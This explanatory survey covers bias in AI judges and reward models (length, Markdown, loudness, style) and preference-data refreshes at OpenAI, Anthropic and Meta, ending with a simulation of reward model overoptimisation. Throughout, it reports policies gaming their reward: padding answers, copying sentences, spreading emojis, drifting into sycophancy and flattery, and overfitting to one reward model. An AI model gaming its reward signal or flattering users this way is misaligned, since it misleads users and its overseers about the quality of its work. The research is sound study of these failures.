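*UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 to grade answers and reports that GPT-4's verdicts matched those of individual human annotators 59.7% of the time, with ties allowed. Newer models also depend on AI judges. For Tülu 3, an open model, GPT-4o rated answers from 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the chosen one. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge compares every pair of answers that the policy writes to a prompt, and its verdicts supply the reward during reinforcement learning.

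In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested whether a model trained on a judge's labels picks up the judge's preferences. Tülu 3's preference data, labelled by GPT-4o, contain almost no comparisons of brands, but DPO still moved the model's recommendations 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data, and treats the result as only a partial explanation.

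Models can also pick up bad habits from preference data that no judge has scored. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B, another open model. Pairs that a GPT model had judged led to less sycophantic agreement than pairs in which the chosen answer simply came from a larger model.

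### Telling a model to write more

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 fixed prompts that resemble what people asked an early chatbot demo. The model under test answers each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo compares that answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities over all the prompts is the model's win rate.

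The benchmark's developers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because human raters had a similar preference for longer answers. That became a problem once other developers began competing for rank. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the score was easy to game. They added one sentence to the prompt, asking the model either for as much detail as possible or for a concise answer with all the necessary information.

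GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The same change in instructions raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 9.2% to 24.4%. With neither instruction, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 both won about 16%, so asking only Claude for detail would have put it well ahead.

### Setting the length term to zero

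Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta \text{length}}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry formula. The calculation has four steps:

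1. Estimate $\gamma_x$, the difficulty of each prompt $x$ for the baseline, from the verdicts on all the models together.
2. For each model separately, estimate its general strength ($\theta_m$), how much its results depend on length ($\phi_m$) and how much they depend on the prompt's difficulty ($\psi_m$).
3. Set the length term to zero and keep everything else.
4. Recompute the probability of winning for each prompt, and average over the 805 prompts.

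Dividing the length difference by its standard deviation, $s$, puts it on a common scale. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. Because step 2 treats models separately, adding a new model doesn't change the older scores.

In an invented example without the prompt term, $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$ and $\phi_m = 0.8$. On a prompt where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the model has a 55% chance of winning. With the length term set to zero, the chance is 40%.

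This table gives the win rates under the two instructions, before and after the correction.

| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
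| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread relative to the average win rate, which makes the improvement look more uniform. That spread fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

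The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The high correlation shows that the judge ranks models much as Arena voters do. Those voters also favour longer answers, so the correlation does not show that length no longer affects the rankings.

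Open models trained with RLHF lost the most. One version of Mistral fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while the June 2023 GPT-4, which wrote short answers, climbed 20 places. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

### What the correction assumes

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which a model wrote more with prompts on which it wrote less. This works only if length affects the judge separately from quality. If a model writes more on subjects where it has more knowledge, the correction removes some of the credit for that knowledge, as LMSYS's style control does.

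Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attack. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. Because the short answers lost, the regression predicted that the model would do well at equal length, and the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%. Unaltered GPT-4 answers score 30% or more, so nobody would gain from this trick, but it shows how far the estimate can be off when length and quality are correlated.

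A related problem arises when a model nearly always writes longer answers than the baseline, because few of its answers show how it would do at equal length. *GIFT* (2025), which introduces a training method, reports a length-controlled win rate of 49%, against 35% for a rival method, although its model's answers were nearly twice as long. It presents the corrected score as confirmation of better quality, but if few of those answers were as short as the baseline's, the score is largely an extrapolation.

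The correction also does not adjust for formatting or tone, so GPT-4's preference for bold text and links, which Zhang and colleagues measured, still counts towards $\theta_m$, the term meant to measure quality. Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include other features.

Correcting a benchmark for length doesn't change the labels that judges produce for training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an AI judge labels the training pairs, and AlpacaEval's judge then scores the trained model. If both judges favor the same style, training on the first judge's labels will raise the AlpacaEval score even if the content is no better. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that controlling length during training lowered benchmark scores after DPO but led to a better model after the reinforcement learning that followed.

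### What the 2026 audits found

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five newer judges on pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer used Markdown and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was padded to nearly three times the length. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other.

| Judge | Markdown | Greater length |
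|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

For every judge except Llama, formatting mattered more than length. Two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time in a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for brevity is based on six pairs out of 50, so it may be noise. But the judges differ enough that a length penalty tuned on one could be wrong for another.

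Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, made the test harder by adding a surface cue to the worse answer and removing it from the better one, then measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. Length reversed 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 11% for length, 22% for attractive formatting, 6% for assertiveness and 8% for sycophancy.

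These rates overstate the bias of the stronger judges. Across all twelve biases in the study, the changes turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong but also turned 291 wrong verdicts right. Many of these reversals were therefore probably ordinary inconsistency. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which clearly indicates bias. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to robustness. Two reward models were both about 83% accurate, but the cues reversed 23% of one's correct verdicts and 11% of the other's.

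Making the answers equally long avoids the need for a statistical correction. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 news articles. At first, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. The team then had a program count the words and send summaries back for revision until they met a target length. The average gap between winner and loser fell from about 13 words to one, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

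Matching length doesn't help if judges can rely on other features of style. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people choose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video, and judges have to predict that choice. The paper's simple regression, which used only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them, scored 65.8 on a measure where guessing gives about 50. A 7-billion-parameter judge that had the text, video and sound scored 66.8.

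On pairs of similar length, the scores were 64.4 and 65.3, so length was not the main shortcut. The judges never saw the models' names, but a word-count classifier could tell which model wrote a description 99.5% of the time. When people preferred the description from the model that usually loses, trained judges still picked the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time.

The labels may be sound, since some models may describe emotions better than others. But a judge can do well by recognising which model wrote a description, without checking it against the video. AlpacaEval's $\theta_m$ is similarly ambiguous, because it includes whatever consistently makes a model's answers win.

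### Comparing two answers or scoring one

Judges can also score each answer on its own, and these scores don't always match their comparisons. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six AI judges of speech quality. They made 80 recordings six decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare recordings favoured the louder version, on average 58% of the time with ties counted as half. This preference was mostly absent when judges scored recordings individually. Of the five judges that could do this, only one rated the louder recordings significantly higher. Another gave both versions identical scores, although it preferred the louder one in 59% of comparisons.

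Human listeners chose the louder version 61% of the time, so this bias isn't unique to AI. The gap between judges and people was larger for wordier sentences with the same meaning, which judges chose 71% of the time and listeners 55%. Adding silence to the shorter recording didn't make it win, so the judges were responding to the extra words rather than the extra time. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length only reduced its preference from 70.1% to 69.5%.

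The same difference between formats appears with text. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on single scores. When two answers were equally good, their single scores tied at least 85% of the time, but judges comparing them directly declared a tie at most 7% of the time.

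One reason is that single scores are coarse. A judge that rates speech from 1 to 5 in whole numbers may slightly favor the louder recording and still give both a 4, while a comparison turns the same slight preference into a win. In that case the single score only hides the bias. But coarseness can't explain the whole difference. Tripathi and colleagues also paired answers that followed every formatting instruction with assertive answers that broke one or more. Single scores still ranked the better answer first, but comparisons often didn't when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions.

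Single scores also have weaknesses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons agree better with human judgement and that single scores are easier to manipulate with text written to fool the judge. Scoring answers separately can't remove a bias already in the votes used for training. Reward models score one answer at a time but learn from comparisons, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests, length still reversed between 12% and 38% of their correct verdicts. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) combined the two formats by having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them, which made the judge harder to distract.

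Comparisons seem least reliable when the answers are nearly equal and the judge must choose anyway. When Zarei and colleagues forced judges to pick between summaries of equal length, the judges changed their pick in 24% to 53% of pairs after the order was swapped. Letting them answer "equal" and assess each criterion in turn cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Soumik allowed ties throughout and found almost no preference for either position. In training data, a forced choice between equally good answers may teach a reward model little except style or noise.

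Better evidence can help a reward model even when it still learns from comparisons. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on people's votes between pairs of websites. One was given only the code, while another was given recordings of an AI agent using the finished site, which could show whether extra code did anything. A policy trained against the second wrote 35.7% less code than one trained against the first, with comparable quality.

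## Fresh comparisons in practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

One remedy for a reward model that overrates a style is a preference refresh, in which the developer asks raters to compare the current policy's answers and retrains the reward model on the new comparisons. The retraining matters because in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bold text, where a frozen judge labelled each round of new answers, the bias grew. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have described refreshes with human raters, but most of their tests measured whether people preferred the new model overall, not whether its style had changed.

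### How a refresh is meant to work

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and answers that the reward model overrates become more common. In a refresh, raters compare the policy's new answers. The developer adds their votes to the old data, retrains the reward model, and continues training the policy against the retrained model, repeating the cycle as needed.

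A bigger initial dataset can't replace fresh comparisons, because there are too many possible answers. A 75-token summary written with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can take more than 10<sup>350</sup> forms. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the usual methods reach the best policy only if the dataset covers all prompts and answers evenly, which is practically impossible. They prove guarantees for methods that keep collecting comparisons as the policy improves, assuming that votes follow a true reward apart from random noise. Under that assumption, every systematic error is in the reward model, where new votes can correct it. The assumption often fails for surface cues, because raters may favour them too.

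An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a reward model trained without padded answers scores longer answers 0.5 higher, whatever the extra text adds. If a policy starts out writing a concise answer and a padded version equally often, training at $\beta = 0.1$ makes it write the padded version 148 times as often, as in the earlier worked example. In the refresh, 60% of raters choose the concise version. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that version a reward lead of ln(60/40), or 0.41, and the optimal policy for the corrected reward writes it about 58 times as often as the padded one.

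This works only if raters reject the padding when they see it. If 62% of them choose the padded version instead, the new votes give padding a lead of 0.49, almost the same as the old error, and the refresh corrects very little.

Raters also need to see padded and concise answers side by side. If the policy writes 148 padded answers for every concise one, and both answers in a pair come from that policy, only about 1.3% of pairs contain one of each, or about 130 in a batch of 10,000. That might be enough, since a few hundred pairs created a preference for bold text in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but those pairs differed only in the bold. Developers can get more varied pairs by taking the two answers from different models.

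### Summaries that copied at OpenAI

OpenAI tried refreshing the comparisons almost continuously with GPT-2, a small predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained it on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and the other two involved summarising Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four outputs.

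In the online version, labellers kept judging the current policy's outputs during training, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, they judged only the original model's outputs. For the two style tasks this made no difference: with 5,000 labels each, the online policy won 50% and 52% of comparisons with the offline one. For the summaries, with 60,000 labels each, the online policy won 64% on Reddit posts and 65% on news. (These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

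With 1,024 texts per comparison, sampling error is about 1.5 points, but the results also varied between training runs. On Reddit posts, an online policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000. The 64% result is therefore weaker evidence for fresh labels than it appears, although they had an advantage on both datasets.

The online policies had learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the text. They varied which ones they copied, for instance by skipping a greeting at the start of a post.

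| Online policy, 60,000 labels | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often it copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Win rate against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Win rate against the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30, as judged by the researchers | 26 | 29 |

Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence taken from the article is usually true. A policy that first learned from human-written summaries and then from labels copied much less, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so some of their preference for copied text was justified.

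Ziegler and colleagues say accuracy doesn't fully explain the labellers' choices. The labellers also strongly preferred copied text to human-written summaries, a preference the researchers had not wanted to teach the model. The researchers think labellers probably used copying as a shortcut, because checking for copied sentences is much faster than checking whether a summary is right. Some of the human-written summaries may also have lost fairly, since the instructions ruled out any information that wasn't in the text.

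Raters can check for copying at a glance, as they can for length or bold text. Labellers saw copying in fresh outputs throughout training and kept choosing it, so the new labels reinforced the behaviour.

The speed of the process made the labels harder to check, because the reward model might already have trained on a careless labeller's choices by the time the system identified that person. Two of the researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, while two labellers agreed only 46% of the time (chance would give 25%). Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches: collect labels, train the reward model, train the policy against it, then collect labels on the new policy's outputs.

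They also had a practical reason to ask for choices instead of scores. In an earlier version, labellers gave scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as people got used to the new outputs, so a 7 from the first week would not have meant the same as a 7 from a later week.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with 52-billion-parameter models and choose between two answers at each turn. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained a new reward model and policy, and gave that policy to the crowdworkers.

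The team had evidence that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's scores rise. They split an earlier dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, so the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model.

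Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't detect errors the two models share. These could include a preference for long answers, learned from the same raters.

Anthropic's KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001 and did little to restrain the policy. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. The quality of the reward model therefore mattered more, because the policy could move a long way towards whatever scored well.

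Crowdworkers clearly preferred the refreshed policies to one trained on the earlier data. The refreshed policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. The other's learned from the same total, split evenly between three sources:

- the original model's answers
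- answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16
- answers from the refreshed policies

All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The result can't be due to the number of comparisons, so it must come from the answers being compared or from the raters. But refreshed policies supplied only a third of the mixture, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the effect of the best-of-16 picks. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, so some of the gain may have come from better judgements.

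As the answers improved, the votes became harder to predict. The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the original model, 70% of those from best-of-16 picks and 67% of those from refreshed policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart. The refreshed policies had also supplied the fewest comparisons, 22,000 against 44,000 and 52,000, so the reward model had less to learn from. The decline does not show whether style influenced the votes more or less, though votes that depended on length would, if anything, be easier to predict.

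Even this reward model overestimated its own policy, predicting a much higher Elo score than crowdworkers' choices produced. This was partly because the model had scored single answers to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policy.

Bai and colleagues were also concerned about diversity. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a policy gives, and comparisons between its answers then provide little information. They partly addressed this by giving crowdworkers several policies at once, from different weeks and different points in training.

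None of these tests measured style. The crowdworkers who compared the final policies came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training votes, so if they shared a taste for confident or well-presented answers, a policy that catered to it would have counted as improved. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Clicking the links would have exposed the error, but the team didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking. Collecting more of their votes on answers with invented links could have made the reward model favour such links even more.

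The helpfulness comparisons became part of the public dataset in which Sharma and colleagues later found that raters favour answers matching the user's beliefs. Length was partly under control because Anthropic's policies could write at most 128 tokens per answer during training.

New votes also can't reward a better style that neither answer has. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. For harmful requests, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful answer at each turn, so the conversations got steadily worse and the data rarely contained a thoughtful reply. The reward model learned what to avoid but not what a good answer looked like. The team partly fixed this by training the policy on more ordinary requests. Collecting another batch of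 the same comparisons probably wouldn't have helped.

### Near-ties in Meta's Llama data

Meta refreshed its data on a much larger scale for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. Annotators supplied about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. For each comparison, they wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly when the policy changed, which made new batches important.

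As the policy improved, annotators rated more pairs as nearly equal and fewer as clear wins. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, which is barely better than chance.

Surface cues probably affect votes more when two answers are close in quality, although neither Anthropic nor Meta tested this. In the earlier worked example, the better answer led by 0.2 on quality but lost most of the votes because its rival had a length advantage of 0.5. With a lead of 2.0, the same length advantage would only lower its chance of winning from 88% to 82%. As quality gaps shrink, a constant preference for length decides more of the votes, and a reward model has less evidence about quality to learn from.

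This effect could be smaller in practice. A policy that has settled on one style writes pairs of answers that are similar in length and formatting as well as quality, so length and formatting have less influence on which one is chosen. Choosing the longer of two equally good answers also does little harm in a single comparison, but it can do harm later if the reward model learns a general preference for length and the policy writes long answers where short ones would be better.

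In *CharacterFlywheel*, a Meta paper about chatbots that play characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on pairs that annotators disagreed about damages a reward model. Three annotators judged each pair. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs with unanimous votes and another on all pairs, using one randomly chosen annotator's vote for each. Both models were right about 71% of the time on unanimous test pairs, so including the contested pairs did no visible harm to accuracy. But the annotators could all have liked the same style, so the test can't show whether either model relied on surface cues.

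Across the Llama 2 batches, the average answer grew from 159 tokens in the first to 259 in the last. Meta was also giving annotators harder prompts over time, which could explain some or all of the growth.

To check for reward hacking, Meta compared its own reward model with a more general one trained on open datasets, and saw no divergence. This is weak evidence about length, because the open data Meta had gathered included WebGPT, Stack Exchange and Anthropic's comparisons. Singhal et al. and Shen et al. found that reward models trained on such data favour longer answers, so the two models may have shared this bias, and the comparison could have missed it.

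For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran six rounds with new comparisons in each. It trained only on pairs in which annotators rated the winner as better or significantly better. This removes near-ties, but it keeps any pair in which a rater strongly preferred one response for its style. In the early rounds, Meta also found style problems in its training data, including too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. It used rules to remove or rebalance the affected examples instead of relying on new votes to correct them.

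### CharacterFlywheel: tracking style between refreshes

*CharacterFlywheel* describes the most detailed attempt by any of the four developer teams to track style across refreshes. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built 15 versions of a model for user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters, so a good result doesn't imply accurate or useful answers.

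After each launch, Meta sampled new conversations, and annotators chose the more engaging of two replies. The team retrained the reward model on old and new comparisons, then updated the policy. Before replacing the old version, they gave the new one to a random group of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement.

Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on earlier and later batches of votes. The votes in this table come from annotators who judged replies in existing conversations. Each row shows a reward model trained on all the data up to that month of 2024.

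| Trained up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On batches it hadn't trained on, a reward model predicted annotators' preferences correctly only 55% to 62% of the time. When annotators held the conversation themselves, accuracy was 50% to 55%, close to chance. Adding the December votes raised accuracy on the December batch from 61.9% to 74.2% without reducing it much on older batches. This is strong evidence that a reward model goes out of date within weeks, the problem that refreshing the data is meant to solve.

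It is less clear what the reward model learned from the new votes. The policy changed between batches, but so did users' requests and the product, which gained image generation during this period. Accuracy on old batches hardly improved as data accumulated, and Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. In their experiment with three annotators, training raised accuracy on individual votes by only one or two points, from 59%. Some of the 74% may therefore come from peculiarities of the December batch rather than from learning more about what people like. Agreement with annotators also doesn't show whether the model has learned to reject an exploited style or to reward it.

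A separate test supports using recent data. The team trained the same starting model on prompts from either conversations with the latest version or older conversations. Engagement per active user was 10.6% higher with the recent prompts. The test measured the benefit of new prompts, not of new votes.

Refreshing the data did not prevent a failure within a single round. The reward model for user traffic scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a second reward model, for internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. When users tried V12, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The policy had overfitted to one reward model before new votes could correct it. Meta now tries to keep such win rates below 65%, which limits how far a policy can move before the next refresh.

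V12 also used far more emojis. Meta responded by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. This is the clearest case among these developers of a surface cue growing and then receding during repeated refreshes. But because the guidelines changed, the decline doesn't show that fresh votes under the old ones would have reduced emoji use. It's also unclear whether emojis caused V12's poor result, since their use had already jumped in V11, one of the most successful versions.

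Meta filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't learn to rely on those differences. This may also leave the model with little evidence against excessive emojis. The team tracked a changing list of features, such as emojis or the phrase "I feel like", and compared how often they occurred in chosen and rejected replies. It repeated the comparison after each stage of training to find out where a feature had started to spread.

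Length stayed under control, at about 50 to 65 tokens per reply across all 15 versions, but stock phrases didn't. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Meta reduced such repetition by 60% with a program that cleaned up the training examples and prompts, so here too the fix didn't come from new votes.

One experiment tested whether the reward model caused the emojis. The team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so it couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy was imitating emojis from earlier turns of the conversation, and they now clean the prompts as well.

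Another possible explanation is that the reward model, which still had access to the words, scored cheerful ones higher, and training therefore increased the emojis that usually go with them. The length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment had a similar side effect on confidence. Either way, new votes about emojis alone would not have stopped the increase.

The share of replies with positive sentiment also rose, from about 45% to 60%, which Meta counts as an improvement. That may be true for a fictional companion, but the week-long user tests can't distinguish better conversation from flattery that keeps people talking. Meta did find that a model trained to predict users' thumbs-up ratings learned to favour flattery, because people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The model also favoured long answers over clarifying questions,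 because users rarely rewarded a question. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning for GPT-4o, but Meta used them only to help rank candidate replies for its training examples.

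## Four rounds of refreshing in a controlled simulation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had no independent measure of the quality of their models' answers, so they couldn't tell whether a refreshed reward model had become more accurate or had only caught up with the raters' latest habits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) replaces the raters with a large reward model and treats its scores as the truth. The researchers could therefore measure the errors of each learned reward model over four rounds of refreshing.

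### A reward model in place of raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this kind of simulation because collecting enough human votes was too expensive. A large "gold" reward model picks the winner in each pair of answers, and a much smaller reward model learns from those picks. The researchers then train a policy against the small model and score its answers with both models. Both scores rise at first, but later the gold score levels off and falls while the small model's score keeps rising, because the policy has begun to exploit the small model's errors. The gap between the two scores measures this overoptimisation.

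The gold model has to be much larger than the learned one, which could otherwise copy it too easily. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the size difference simulates human preferences being too complex for a finite network to capture.

Wolf and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters from AlpacaFarm, whose developers trained it on human votes. The learned reward models have 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the policy has 410 million. All are very small by current standards.

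The team plotted the scores against the policy's KL distance from the original model. This is the average logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the probability of the policy's answers. For an answer of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, a distance of 200 means that each token has become about 2.2 times as likely on average. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so even at that distance it took only 0.02 points off the reward, and almost nothing except the reward model's accuracy kept the policy from going wrong.

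### The loop and its three choices

Each run starts from a model that has learned to answer from examples but has had no preference training. A round then has seven steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model picks the winner of each pair.
3. The team decides which comparisons, new and old, to train on.
4. They train a new reward model on these, always from the same starting checkpoint.
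5. They decide whether to combine it with the reward models from earlier rounds.
6. They decide which policy to start training from.
7. They train that policy with PPO for 6,000 steps, and it writes the answers for the next round.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 are the design choices that the study compares.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Only the newest 1,000; all collected so far; 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds |
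| Reward models | Only the newest; the average of all their scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original model; the latest policy; a blend of the policies at the start and end of the last round |

The team ran nearly every configuration eight times with different random seeds. Every 300 training steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 prompts that neither the policy nor the reward models had trained on.

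### How far the gap closed

The best configuration kept all the comparisons, used only the newest reward model and restarted the policy from the original model. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed in each round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same KL distance. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

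The difference was greatest at large distances. With a single round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 and turned negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive score at those distances, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on.

That includes the runs that used only the newest comparisons, which are the most informative about refreshing itself. Their fourth reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, like the first, and the policy had the same starting point. Only the answers in the comparisons had changed, so the fresh answers must have prevented the collapse. Anthropic's controlled comparison could not isolate this effect.

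Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones training makes more probable. Wolf and colleagues so also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. The distributions grew more alike as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's training data, then diverged as the policy moved past them. This happened in every round, though fastest in the first. A refresh extends the range in which the reward model is reliable, but the policy can still leave that range.

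### Keeping old comparisons

Training on all comparisons beat training on only the newest, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200. Most of the advantage probably came from having more data, rather than from mixing old and new answers. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all comparisons had 4,000 of them. When the amount of data was held at 1,000 comparisons, drawing them from all rounds did only slightly better than using the newest.

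Such small datasets may exaggerate the benefit of keeping old comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the accumulated data reached 2,000 comparisons in the second round, which is also when keeping all of it began to give better results. The threshold may differ for their models, but a developer with a million comparisons per round would probably lose less by discarding old ones.

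Even so, there is little reason to replace the old data each round instead of adding to it. Both approaches need 4,000 labels over four rounds, and with human raters the labels are usually the main expense. Accumulation only adds training time, because the reward models go through ten batches in total (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) instead of four.

Old comparisons can do harm when the standard for judging responses changes. The gold model's standard stays fixed, but Meta rewrote its annotators' guidelines when its character chatbots began to overuse emojis. Votes cast under the old guidelines may contradict the new ones, and a developer would then have to relabel or drop those votes.

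More data also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the single-round simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned models of up to 4 billion parameters. The improvement in gold score grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL distance the policy may travel. If the policy is free to move far enough, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 10%, and going from 4,000 to 16,000 adds another 8%. All their comparisons came from one fixed model's answers, so the formula describes a larger dataset without any refreshing. It also implies that a developer who collects more data should let the policy move only slightly further, since the useful distance grows with the logarithm of $M$.

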